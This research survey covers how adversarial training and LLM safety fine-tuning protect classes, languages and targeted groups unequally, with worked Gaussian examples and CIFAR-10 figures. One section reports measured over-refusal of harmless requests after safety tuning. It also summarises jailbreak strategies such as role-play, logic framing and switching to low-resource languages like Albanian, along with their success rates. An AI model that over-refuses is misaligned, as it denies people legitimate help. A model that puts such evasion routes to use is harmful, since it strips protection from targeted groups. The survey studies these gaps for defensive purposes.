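# Unequal protection from adversarial training and safety fine-tuning across classes, languages and demographic groups

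## What adversarial training and safety fine-tuning do, and what counts as a group

Adversarial training and safety fine-tuning both aim to keep a machine-learning model behaving well when someone tries to make it misbehave. Adversarial training was developed mainly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". It trains the classifier on pictures altered to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Safety fine-tuning is used on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It teaches a model that already writes fluent text to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Researchers often report the success of either method as a single average, which can hide large differences between groups. A classifier may resist attack far better on some classes than on others, and a chatbot may refuse a request in English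 that it grants in Albanian.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the changed version a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes.

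The attack chooses tiny shifts that raise the classifier's training loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. It uses calculus to find which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel one small step in that direction. Each step has little effect alone, but the effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, steps of size $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the total shift can be large for an image, which has many pixels.

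One remedy is to add such images to the training set with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of the same size, and the error rate stayed at 86% or higher, so the improvement came from training on the damaging changes rather than from more varied images.

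Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into the objective that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters and $L$ the loss. The alteration $\delta$ must come from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, typically all changes that move no pixel by more than some small $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed alteration that increases the loss most for a given image and model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make that average as small as possible.

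Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeating the gradient step several times, pulling the image back inside the allowed set after each step, and then trained on the resulting image. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but there is no guarantee against attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$. Early results were modest even inside $\mathcal{S}$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

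This gives two ways to score a classifier. Its clean error is the share of unaltered images it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share of images it gets wrong under at least one allowed alteration. Leaving the image alone counts as an allowed alteration, so robust error is always at least as high as clean error.

The objective takes the worst case over alterations of each image, then the expectation, or average, over images. This allows unequal protection because the objective has no term for how the remaining loss is spread, so a model can reach a good value by doing very well on some classes and poorly on others.

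### Safety fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This training alone does little to make the model treat a request for a poison differently from a request for a soup recipe. Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards, commonly in two stages.

In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate example answers that refuse harmful requests and give useful replies to the rest. The second stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better answer, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred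 answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those the model gave before preference training, so that the model does not drift too far.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran both stages on several open models, using harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. For Olmo-3-7B, the supervised stage cut the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully) from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised over-refusal (the share of harmless requests that it refuses) from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered attack success to 2.9% and over-refusal to 19.8%. The over-refusal figures may be too high, since safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Even so, training made the model refuse too many harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

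Models that refuse more harmless prompts are not reliably safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and unsafe compliance in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them ($r = -0.03$). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

Safety fine-tuning differs from adversarial training in what has to stay fixed and in how the model is trained. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier must keep its label when the picture changes a little, while a language model must avoid harmful output for any prompt, and two prompts that ask for the same thing may have no words in common. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also averages over a collection of requests, with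 no inner step that searches for the wording most likely to defeat the model.

A jailbreak is a prompt built to extract an answer that a safety-tuned model would otherwise refuse. It may, for instance, ask the model to play a fictional character or hide the request in a data format. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested four such strategies on 14 models, using requests for hate speech. The models resisted about 30% of the role-play attacks in English, but only about 7% of those that presented the hate speech as an exercise in logic.

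Developers combine the two kinds of training when they put attack prompts into the fine-tuning data. Brito and colleagues did this with a small Llama model of about one billion parameters. They collected jailbreaks that had worked on the model, then trained it with DPO, using its own harmful answer as the rejected response and a refusal written by Google's Gemini as the preferred one. This is safety fine-tuning on adversarial data, though the attacks were all collected before training began.

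Hu and colleagues keep the inner maximisation as well. A language model turns each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding. Their procedure shifts those numbers in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more likely relative to a refusal, then trains the model to refuse at that shifted point. The loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta),$$

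which the attack pushes up by choosing $\delta$ and the training pushes down by changing $\theta$. This is Mądry's objective carried over to text, with one awkward gap: a small shift in the embeddings of an English sentence does not amount to a translation of it.

Training on known attacks is likely to make systems refuse some harmless prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes an industry test of how far jailbreaks degrade a system's safety, and predicts that developers may increasingly set their systems to refuse prompts with features of a known jailbreak. Harmless prompts can have those features too.

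### Four things called a "group"

Claims about unequal protection compare groups, and the literature uses that word for at least four things.

For image classifiers, a group is usually all the inputs that share a true class, such as all the pictures that actually show cats. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a classifier that withstood attack on 67% of car images but 17% of cat images, although the data set has equal numbers of each.

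A group can also be defined by who is in the picture or who is using the system. Xu and colleagues worry that a face-identification system could give different ethnic communities different levels of security. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two chatbot models harmless sentences to complete and varied only how the user introduced himself. Gemma-3-12B refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were White, while Qwen-3-VL-8B refused no one. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals in the whole experiment were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

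A group can also be the people a harmful request targets, who may never have used the system. Most safety benchmarks sort requests by type of harm and file every attack on a minority under a heading like "identity hate". Brito and colleagues sorted attacks by the group targeted. They wrote about 44,000 jailbreaks against 16 minority groups, spreading the same strategies evenly across them, and found that the share a single model repelled could differ by as much as 42 percentage points depending on the target. Resistance was among the strongest for attacks on Black people and among the weakest for attacks on people with disabilities.

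A group may also be a kind of harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an evaluation of how models refuse, the models declined about 95% of requests about violent crime but 47% of those for specialised advice. Some of that gap may be deliberate, since a developer can reasonably consider bad financial advice less serious than help with a murder. But it is harder to attribute every gap to policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 92% of the violent-crime requests and 17% of those involving defamation. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take in sound and images, Muse Spark 1.2 had a low overall rate of unsafe answers but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

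Language overlaps with all of these groupings, since a request in Albanian can involve any kind of harm, target anyone, and come from either a native speaker or someone using a translation program. Neuwinger and colleagues translated the same harmful requests into 59 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B answered 2.4% of them harmfully in French and 25.8% in Albanian, while Qwen3.5-27B answered no more than 1.2% harmfully in any language. Language can also change the size of the gaps between target groups. When Brito and colleagues repeated their test in Portuguese, the order of the target groups stayed much the same, but the advantage for Black people over the average shrank from 12.3 points to 4.9.

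Equal treatment of one kind of group is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment of the others, as tests of GPT-4o mini illustrate. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm White", to the start of social-media posts by people in distress. Across six models, including GPT-4o mini, refusal rates for marginalised and majority writers differed by at most two points in all but one comparison, and no model refused the marginalised writers more often. Brito and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini repelled 28% of their English attacks, and that every model family they examined protected the people targeted unequally. Because the first test concerned offering support and the second resisting attacks, they do not show that the choice of group alone explains the contrast. They do show that a model that treats the people asking equally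 still needs to be checked for unequal protection of the people attacked.

A model can also treat groups evenly while giving them almost no protection. The smallest Qwen-3 model that Brito and colleagues tested repelled about 2% of attacks on each target group.

### Why unequal protection matters

Unequal protection is unfair because some people get less protection than others from the same product. It is also a security problem because an attacker can look for the weakest case. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is unsafe because its sign recogniser, despite scoring well overall, is easy to fool on a few particular signs.

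Both reasons apply to languages with little text available for training. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that speakers of these languages are the least protected users, and that the same languages offer an easy route for misuse. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to an average of 13.7% of the translated requests. The rate for Albanian was nearly twice that, and an attacker who fails in Albanian can try again in Bengali.

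For other groups, the security argument depends on whether an attacker can switch between them. An attacker can easily change the language of a request or who they claim to be. But someone who wants abuse written about one community gains nothing if the model will produce insults about another, so unequal protection across targets is mainly a fairness problem that affects the people the model protects least. Kinds of harm are an intermediate case, because a person set on one particular crime cannot swap it for another, but a person who simply wants to do damage can pick whichever kind the model is least protected against.

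## Why adversarial training favours easy classes over hard ones

Adversarial training lowers robust error for every class, but it tends to help least in the classes where the classifier already made the most mistakes, and those classes also lose the most clean accuracy. Several research groups reported this independently in 2020 and 2021. *GF-Score* (2026), a method for scoring robustness class by class, credits the first documented case to Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Xu and colleagues called this disparity the "robust fairness" problem and proposed an explanation based on how widely the examples of each class vary. A second explanation is based on how closely the classes resemble each other. Evidence supports both explanations, but neither accounts for all of the measurements.

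### The gap on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues compared two copies of PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained one on unaltered images and the other adversarially, with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The test attack had the same limit.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) |
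|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

After ordinary training, robust error was 100% in every class, meaning the attack always succeeded. Adversarial training cut robust error by 17 percentage points for cats but raised their clean error by 23 points. For cars, it cut robust error by 66 points and raised clean error by 4.

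Xu and colleagues call the part of robust error beyond clean error the boundary error. It covers images that are right when unaltered but lie so close to the classifier's boundary that an allowed alteration pushes them across:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Robust error is 82.7% for cats (34.8% clean error plus 47.9% added by the attack) and 34.3% for cars (6.1% plus 28.2%). Clean error, which a user would notice even without an attack, accounts for about 29 of the 48 points between them. The rest of the difference arises because the network is more vulnerable to attacks on cats. Among images it recognised correctly when unaltered, the attack fooled it on 73% of cats and 30% of cars.

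A class's clean error after ordinary training predicts its robust error after adversarial training fairly well, but not perfectly. Deer and horses had similar clean errors, at 6.1% and 5.2%, but their robust errors were 74.7% and 47.0%. Dogs had a higher clean error than deer but a lower robust error.

### How widely the pattern holds

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider network, WRN28. Adversarial training raised clean error from 10.0% to 24.6% for cats and from 1.9% to 4.9% for cars. Robust error after training was 77.2% for cats and 29.3% for cars. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the hardest digit was 8. Its clean error rose from 6.1% to 19.8%, and its robust error after training was 73.7%, compared with 38.8% for the digit 1.

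The pattern also held when the defence changed. It appeared with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also learns from unaltered images and adds a penalty whenever an alteration changes the network's output. It also appeared when the attack had a limit on the overall size of the alteration (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead of on each pixel. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, does not train on attacked images, but it still had high errors on cats and dogs and low ones on cars and ships.

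Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured robustness class by class on six data sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits easy enough for overall robust accuracy to pass 95%, the best and worst classes differed by 6 points. The largest gaps reached 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and up to 80 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. These gaps are not strictly comparable, because a data set with more classes is more likely to contain an extreme one.

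They ran five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained with Mądry's original method and with three later refinements (TRADES, MART and HE). In all twenty combinations of training method and attack, car was the most robust class and cat the least.

Weak attacks understate the gap between easy and hard classes. Tian and colleagues built a stronger attack by rescaling the network's confidence scores before calculating which way to change each pixel. It cut the HE network's average robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for horses, 16.9 for cats and 24.9 for deer. Much of the hard classes' apparent protection had come from the weaker attack's failure to find changes that would fool the network.

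Benz and colleagues tested whether different networks have the same weak classes. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Among networks with quite different designs, all with ordinary training, similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. It was lower on MNIST digits, at 0.64 for the two networks compared. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay had little effect, with similarity staying above 0.97. Among five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, similarity was 0.92 or more.

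The data mostly determine which classes are weak, and adversarial training enlarges the existing pattern. In one of Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the worst class lay about 9 points below average clean accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. The weakest class also depends on the kind of disturbance. Cat was weakest under attack, but dog was weakest under most of the natural corruptions they tried, such as frost or coarse pixels.

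### Two classes with unequal spread

To explain why training would enlarge the pattern, Xu and colleagues analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, equally common. Each is a cloud of points following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in $d$ dimensions, and the clouds differ only in where they are and how far they spread:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=+1, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I)\ \text{ if } y=-1, \qquad \theta = (\eta,\dots,\eta)$$

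Because $K > 1$, the $+1$ class is more scattered. It is the hard class because more of its points fall in the other class's region.

The linear classifier takes a weighted sum of a point's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Every coordinate is equally informative, so the best weights are all equal, with or without an attacker, and only the threshold is left to choose.

Average error is lowest where the two clouds are equally dense. At the midpoint between the centres, the scattered class is denser than the compact one, provided the centres are reasonably far apart. The best threshold therefore lies on the easy class's side of the midpoint. This favours the hard class, though not by enough to make the errors equal. Xu and colleagues derive the exact rule, which is to predict the hard class when $\sum_i x_i + b > 0$, with

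$$b(\eta) = \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta \;-\; K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + d\sigma^2\,\frac{2\log K}{K^2-1}}$$

Suppose an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. The most damaging shift subtracts $\epsilon$ from every coordinate of a hard-class point and adds $\epsilon$ to every coordinate of an easy-class point. This moves the two clouds towards each other without changing their shape. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising clean error for two clouds with centres at $\pm(\eta-\epsilon)$, and the solution is the same formula with $\eta-\epsilon$ in place of $\eta$.

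Since $b$ grows with $\eta$, the adversarially trained classifier has a smaller $b$, so its threshold lies closer to the hard class. The reason is easiest to see when the clouds are far apart, because the best threshold then lies about the same number of standard deviations from each centre. Its distance from the midpoint is therefore a fixed fraction, $(K-1)/(K+1)$, of the distance from the midpoint to either centre. When the centres move closer together, the threshold moves back towards the midpoint. The unaltered test points stay where they were, so more hard-class points fall on the wrong side of the threshold and fewer easy-class points do.

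Xu and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions, with centres at $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, variances 2 and 1, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The errors are easy to compute. The sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ has mean 4 and variance 4 in the hard class, and mean $-4$ and variance 2 in the easy class. The two densities are equal where

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(s-4)^2/8} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,e^{-(s+4)^2/4},$$

which gives $s = -0.56$. The attack can change the sum by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so adversarial training solves the same equation with 3 in place of 4 and puts the threshold at $s = -0.35$.

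| Error (%) | Hard class | Easy class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary training | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Clean, adversarial training | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Robust, ordinary training | 3.74 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Robust, adversarial training | 4.68 | 3.06 | 3.87 |

Adversarial training reduces average robust error, as intended, but only by about a tenth of a point. It lowers the easy class's robust error by 1.2 points and raises the hard class's by 0.9. Under ordinary training, the easy class had the higher robust error, because the threshold lay nearer to it and a perturbation of fixed size is larger relative to its narrower spread. A larger training perturbation moves the threshold further towards the hard class. At $\epsilon = 1$, clean error is 2.0% for the hard class and 0.3% for the easy class.

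In this example the easy class's clean error falls, but in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 it rose in all ten classes. To match this, Xu and colleagues add many weak coordinates, in which the class centres lie closer to zero than $\epsilon$. An ordinary classifier uses these coordinates because they are informative in combination, but an adversarially trained one ignores them because the attacker can reverse each one. Both classes then lose accuracy, and their third theorem states that the hard class loses more.

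Suppose we add a hundred coordinates to the worked example, with centres at $\pm 0.3$ and the same variances as before. Ordinary training now gives clean errors of 0.04% for the hard class and 0.03% for the easy one, but an attack of size 0.5 raises these to 32% and 74%. Adversarial training discards the hundred coordinates and returns to the classifier in the table. Clean error rises to 1.5% for the hard class and 0.5% for the easy one, and robust error falls to 4.7% and 3.1%. Both classes now lose clean accuracy and gain robustness, but the hard class loses more and gains less, as on CIFAR-10.

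The extended model assumes that the hard class is more scattered in both the strong and the weak coordinates. A result from Benz and colleagues is consistent with this. They built two sets of images, one containing mainly features that survive attack and the other mainly features that do not, and trained a network on each. Both networks showed the gap between classes.

### Classes that resemble each other

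Benz and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that a class is hard when another class looks very much like it. Cat and dog had the lowest accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the network mostly mistook them for each other, about equally often in both directions. CIFAR-100 allows a broader check because its 100 classes are divided into 20 groups of five related classes. The network often confused classes within the group "people" but almost never confused classes in "people" with classes in "reptiles".

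Those networks had ordinary training, but Tian and colleagues saw the same thing when adversarially trained networks were attacked. The networks confused the digits 6 and 8, and one animal with another. On STL-10, an image dataset similar to CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made a network mistake a dog for a truck.

Confusion tables cannot show why a class is weak, since any weak class must be confused with something. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the other classes matter. They used TRADES to train one classifier on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four vehicles. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes among animals and the highest among vehicles. The cat images were identical in both runs, so their variety cannot explain the change. In this experiment, how hard a class was depended on the other classes in the training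 set.

Next they paired birds with deer, horses or trucks, three classes that are about equally easy when paired with each other. Deer were closest to birds and trucks furthest away. Accuracy on birds was higher, and the gap between the two classes smaller, when the other class was further from birds, both with and without an attack. This may also help explain why results for deer and horses differed so much in Xu and colleagues' measurements, since deer are closer than horses to birds, which are a hard class.

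Lee and colleagues measured how far apart the ten CIFAR-10 classes lie inside a TRADES network. They averaged the output of the last layer before the final decision over each class's images to get a centre, then computed each centre's average distance from the others. Classes with a small average distance tended to have low robust accuracy. The spread of a class around its own centre, measured in the same layer, showed no such relationship. This is limited evidence against the account based on spread, because there are only ten data points and the distances come from the trained network itself. A network that had failed to separate cats from dogs for some other reason would also put their centres close together. The experiments that swap the companion classes are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

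Lee and colleagues also proved a version of the Gaussian result, in which the hard class's error is lower and the gap between the classes is smaller when their centres are further apart. This holds for both ordinary and adversarial training. They add that, in high dimensions, adversarial training widens the gap more when the classes are close. But their theorems keep Xu and colleagues' assumption that one class is more scattered than the other, and with only two classes, closeness alone does not produce a gap. If two equally common classes have the same spread, the best threshold is halfway between them and their errors are equal, however close they are.

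With three classes, similarity can make error unequal even when every class has the same spread. Suppose three clouds of points lie in a row, each with a standard deviation of 1, with neighbouring centres 4 units apart and a threshold halfway between each neighbouring pair. The outer classes each have a clean error of 2.3%, while the middle class has 4.6% because its points can be misclassified on both sides. An attack of size 0.5 raises these figures to 6.7% and 13.4%, widening the gap from 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. Similarity can therefore make robust error more unequal than clean error in this example. But adversarial training would not move either threshold, so similarity does not explain why such training makes clean error more unequal. That requires some other asymmetry, possibly unequal spread.

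### Is the gap only a by-product of lower accuracy?

Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, and ordinary classifiers are already slightly less accurate on some classes than on others. Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that this gap widens only because the classifier makes more errors overall, and they are spread across classes in the same uneven way.

A good part of the wider gap in clean error between easy and hard classes may arise because adversarial training multiplies every class's error by a similar factor. In the CIFAR-10 table, the average error across the ten classes is 5.8% after ordinary training and 16.2% after adversarial training, or 2.8 times as high. Multiplying each class's ordinary error by 2.8 would give 31.7% for cats and 5.1% for cars, a gap of 27 points. The measured errors were 34.8% and 6.1%, a gap of 29 points. In relative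 terms, cats did not fare worse than cars, since both errors more than tripled.

Other classes fit this rule less well. It underestimates the error rate for birds (18% predicted, 23% actual) and deer (17% predicted, 21% actual), and overestimates it for horses (15% predicted, 10% actual) and ships (10% predicted, 6% actual). Adversarial training therefore did more than scale up the old errors, but the comparison between cats and cars, which papers on the subject quote most often, is weak evidence of that.

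Xu and colleagues answer the objection with their theory. In their two-dimensional example, average clean error rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while the gap between the classes grows from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. This proves that adversarial training can widen a gap with little loss of average accuracy, but it does not show how much of the gap in a real network arises this way.

The evidence is better for robust error, because researchers can raise average robustness and measure how the gap changes. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), Ma, Wang and Liu trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, then tested each version with a single-step attack of 16/255. Average robust accuracy rose from 28.9% with the weakest training to 41.3% with the strongest. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4% and on horses from 39.9% to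 51.4%, but accuracy on cats fell at every step, from 12.0% to 7.8%, and accuracy on deer fell from 17.5% to 13.7%.

Stronger training left cats less protected than weaker training had, so the gap did not grow only because hard classes improved more slowly. A falling average cannot explain it either, because the average improved as the gap grew. Ma and colleagues also found that the spread grew under stronger attacks, but those figures are harder to interpret. Under a 20-step attack of 16/255, the weakest version classified only 3.3% of images correctly on average, which left no room for any class to fall far below the others.

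Tian and colleagues' comparison of training methods also shows easy classes gaining more than hard ones, once their stronger attack replaces the standard one. Under the standard attack, MART appeared to raise robust accuracy on cats from 25.3% with Mądry's method to 35.4%. Under the stronger attack, the increase was only from 25.2% to 26.3%. On cars, MART kept most of its advantage, with 77.1% against 72.0% for Mądry's method. TRADES averaged 2.8 points higher than Mądry's method, but it gained 8 points on cars and only 1 on cats. All three refinements of Mądry's method in the comparison had a wider gap between best and worst class than the original.

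### What the linear model cannot show about deep networks

The Gaussian model shows that an objective based on average robust error can be enough to disadvantage a hard class, even when data is plentiful and the training has no flaw. Its theorems compare the best possible linear classifiers for distributions that are known exactly, whereas a deep network learns from a limited number of images, against attacks that only approximate the worst case, and is not guaranteed to end up near the best solution. Xu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on simulated points from the two Gaussian distributions. Both behaved as the theory predicts, which extends the result to slightly more flexible classifiers but not to photographs.

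The effects in the model are also small. In the worked example, the threshold moves by about a fifth of a unit between centres that are eight units apart, and no error changes by more than 1.2 points, while the differences between CIFAR-10 classes can reach tens of points. Adding weak coordinates brings the model closer to the measurements, but choosing how many to add and how weak to make them can produce a gap of almost any size, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but is little help in predicting its size.

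A larger training perturbation can widen or narrow the gap between classes, depending on which class is more vulnerable at the start. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes, the spread in robust accuracy grows steadily with the training perturbation if the hard class starts out more vulnerable. In the two-dimensional example, the easy class starts out more vulnerable. As the training perturbation rises from 0 to 0.5, the gap in robust error closes and then reopens with the hard class having the higher error.

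The most important limitation is that the trade-off between classes in a linear classifier may not apply to a deep network. With the weights fixed, a linear classifier has a single threshold, and moving it can help one class only by hurting the other. A deep network can bend its boundary, so it can give cats more room where they border on dogs without changing the border between cars and trucks. Xu and colleagues' results for two networks suggest that this flexibility matters. The wider WRN28 had lower robust error than the PreAct-ResNet18 on both cars (29.3% against 34.3%) and cats (77.2% against 82.7%), and its clean error on cats was 10 points lower. The extra capacity did not narrow the gap in robust error between the two classes, which stayed at about 48 points.

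## How rare classes and demographic groups fare in image models

CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, and the network has to predict those classes. In data about people, some groups often appear in far fewer pictures, and a person's race or sex may have nothing to do with the label. Nearly all the evidence that adversarial training protects groups unequally comes from object classes. The much smaller body of evidence about people mostly shows how easily an attack fools ordinary networks on different groups, without testing how adversarial training changes the difference.

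### Distance to the decision boundary

Two groups can have equal accuracy and still differ in how easy they are to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that labels every point correctly. Its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, runs close to one subgroup. Perturbations of a fixed maximum size can push 70% of that subgroup across the boundary, but only 30% of the other. With a different boundary that also classifies all the same data correctly, those perturbations can push 30% of each subgroup across.

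They call such a difference robustness bias: the members of a group lie significantly closer to the boundary, or further from it, than everyone else. To measure it for a group $P$, they plot

$$\hat I_P(\tau) = \text{share of } P \text{ labelled correctly and more than } \tau \text{ from the boundary}.$$

The curve starts at the group's accuracy when $\tau = 0$ and falls as $\tau$ grows. The area under it equals the group's average distance from the boundary, with misclassified members counted as zero. The bias score is the relative difference between this area and the area for everyone else, so a negative score means the group is easier to attack. The score mixes differences in accuracy with differences in distance, so a group with more errors scores lower even if its correctly classified members are as far from the boundary as everyone else's.

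Nobody can compute the distance exactly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds. Two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for the smallest alteration that changes the label, and any alteration they find gives an upper bound. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound, a radius within which the label very probably stays the same, but this bound applies to a smoothed version of the network. The team checked these estimates on a linear model, where the exact distance can be computed, using 151 groups from five data sets. The attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing did so in 101. Guessing would get about half right, so a smoothing estimate for any single group is weak evidence.

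The main face data set was UTKFace, about 23,700 photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The networks sorted faces into five age brackets and were right 66% to 71% of the time. In every network, predictions tended to be less robust for photographs of Black people and more robust for photographs of Asian people. Gender made less difference, and on Adience, another face data set, robustness barely differed between men and women.

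The size of the racial gap varied between networks, so it depends on the model as well as the photographs. After one pass through the face data, networks pretrained on ImageNet showed some bias, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none but was still close to guessing at random. All of these networks had ordinary training, so the results show how vulnerable they were before any defence was added.

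### When one class is rarer than another

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analysed how adversarial training affects clean error when one class is $R$ times as common as the other. Xu and colleagues had assumed equally common classes with unequal spread. Here the classes are Gaussian clouds with the same spread and only their frequencies differ. For the best linear classifier,

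$$\text{error}_{\text{rare}} = \Phi\!\left(-a + \frac{\log R}{s}\right), \qquad \text{error}_{\text{common}} = \Phi\!\left(-a - \frac{\log R}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. All distances are in standard deviations, measured in the direction the classifier uses. The distance $a$ runs from the midpoint to either class centre, and $s$ is the separation between the centres that remains after the attack. Without an attacker, $s = 2a$.

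Adversarial training usually makes $a$ smaller, because the classifier stops using directions that are informative but easy to attack. The smaller $a$ raises the error of both classes. Adversarial training also makes $s$ smaller, which moves the threshold towards the rare class. An attacker makes more points ambiguous, and a classifier that minimises average error should favour the common class on ambiguous points.

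In their numerical example, each class has four strongly informative coordinates centred at $\pm 1$ and 48 weak ones centred at $\pm 0.5$. Under an attack of size 0.75, the best classifier does not use the weak coordinates. This cuts $a$ from 4 to 2 and $s$ from 8 to 1. The formula gives these clean errors, first for equally common classes and then for $R = e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Clean error (%) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
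|---|---|---|
| Either class, equally common | 0.003 | 2.3 |
| Common class, $R \approx 7.4$ | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Rare class, $R \approx 7.4$ | 0.009 | 50 |

Both classes lose about two points of accuracy when they have equal numbers. With unequal numbers, the threshold lands exactly on the centre of the rare class, so the classifier gets half of that class wrong, while the common class loses almost nothing. Hu, Wu and colleagues prove that, in this Gaussian setting, the gap in clean accuracy is wider for the best robust classifier than for the best ordinary one whenever $R > 1$. The extra gap grows with $R$ as long as no class's error exceeds 50%.

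Class imbalance cannot explain the gap between cats and cars on CIFAR-10, because the dataset has the same number of images in each class. When one class is more scattered than another, the threshold from ordinary training favours the scattered class, and adversarial training removes some of that advantage. A rare class is already at a disadvantage under ordinary training, and adversarial training makes it worse. Both effects would probably harm a class that is rare and scattered.

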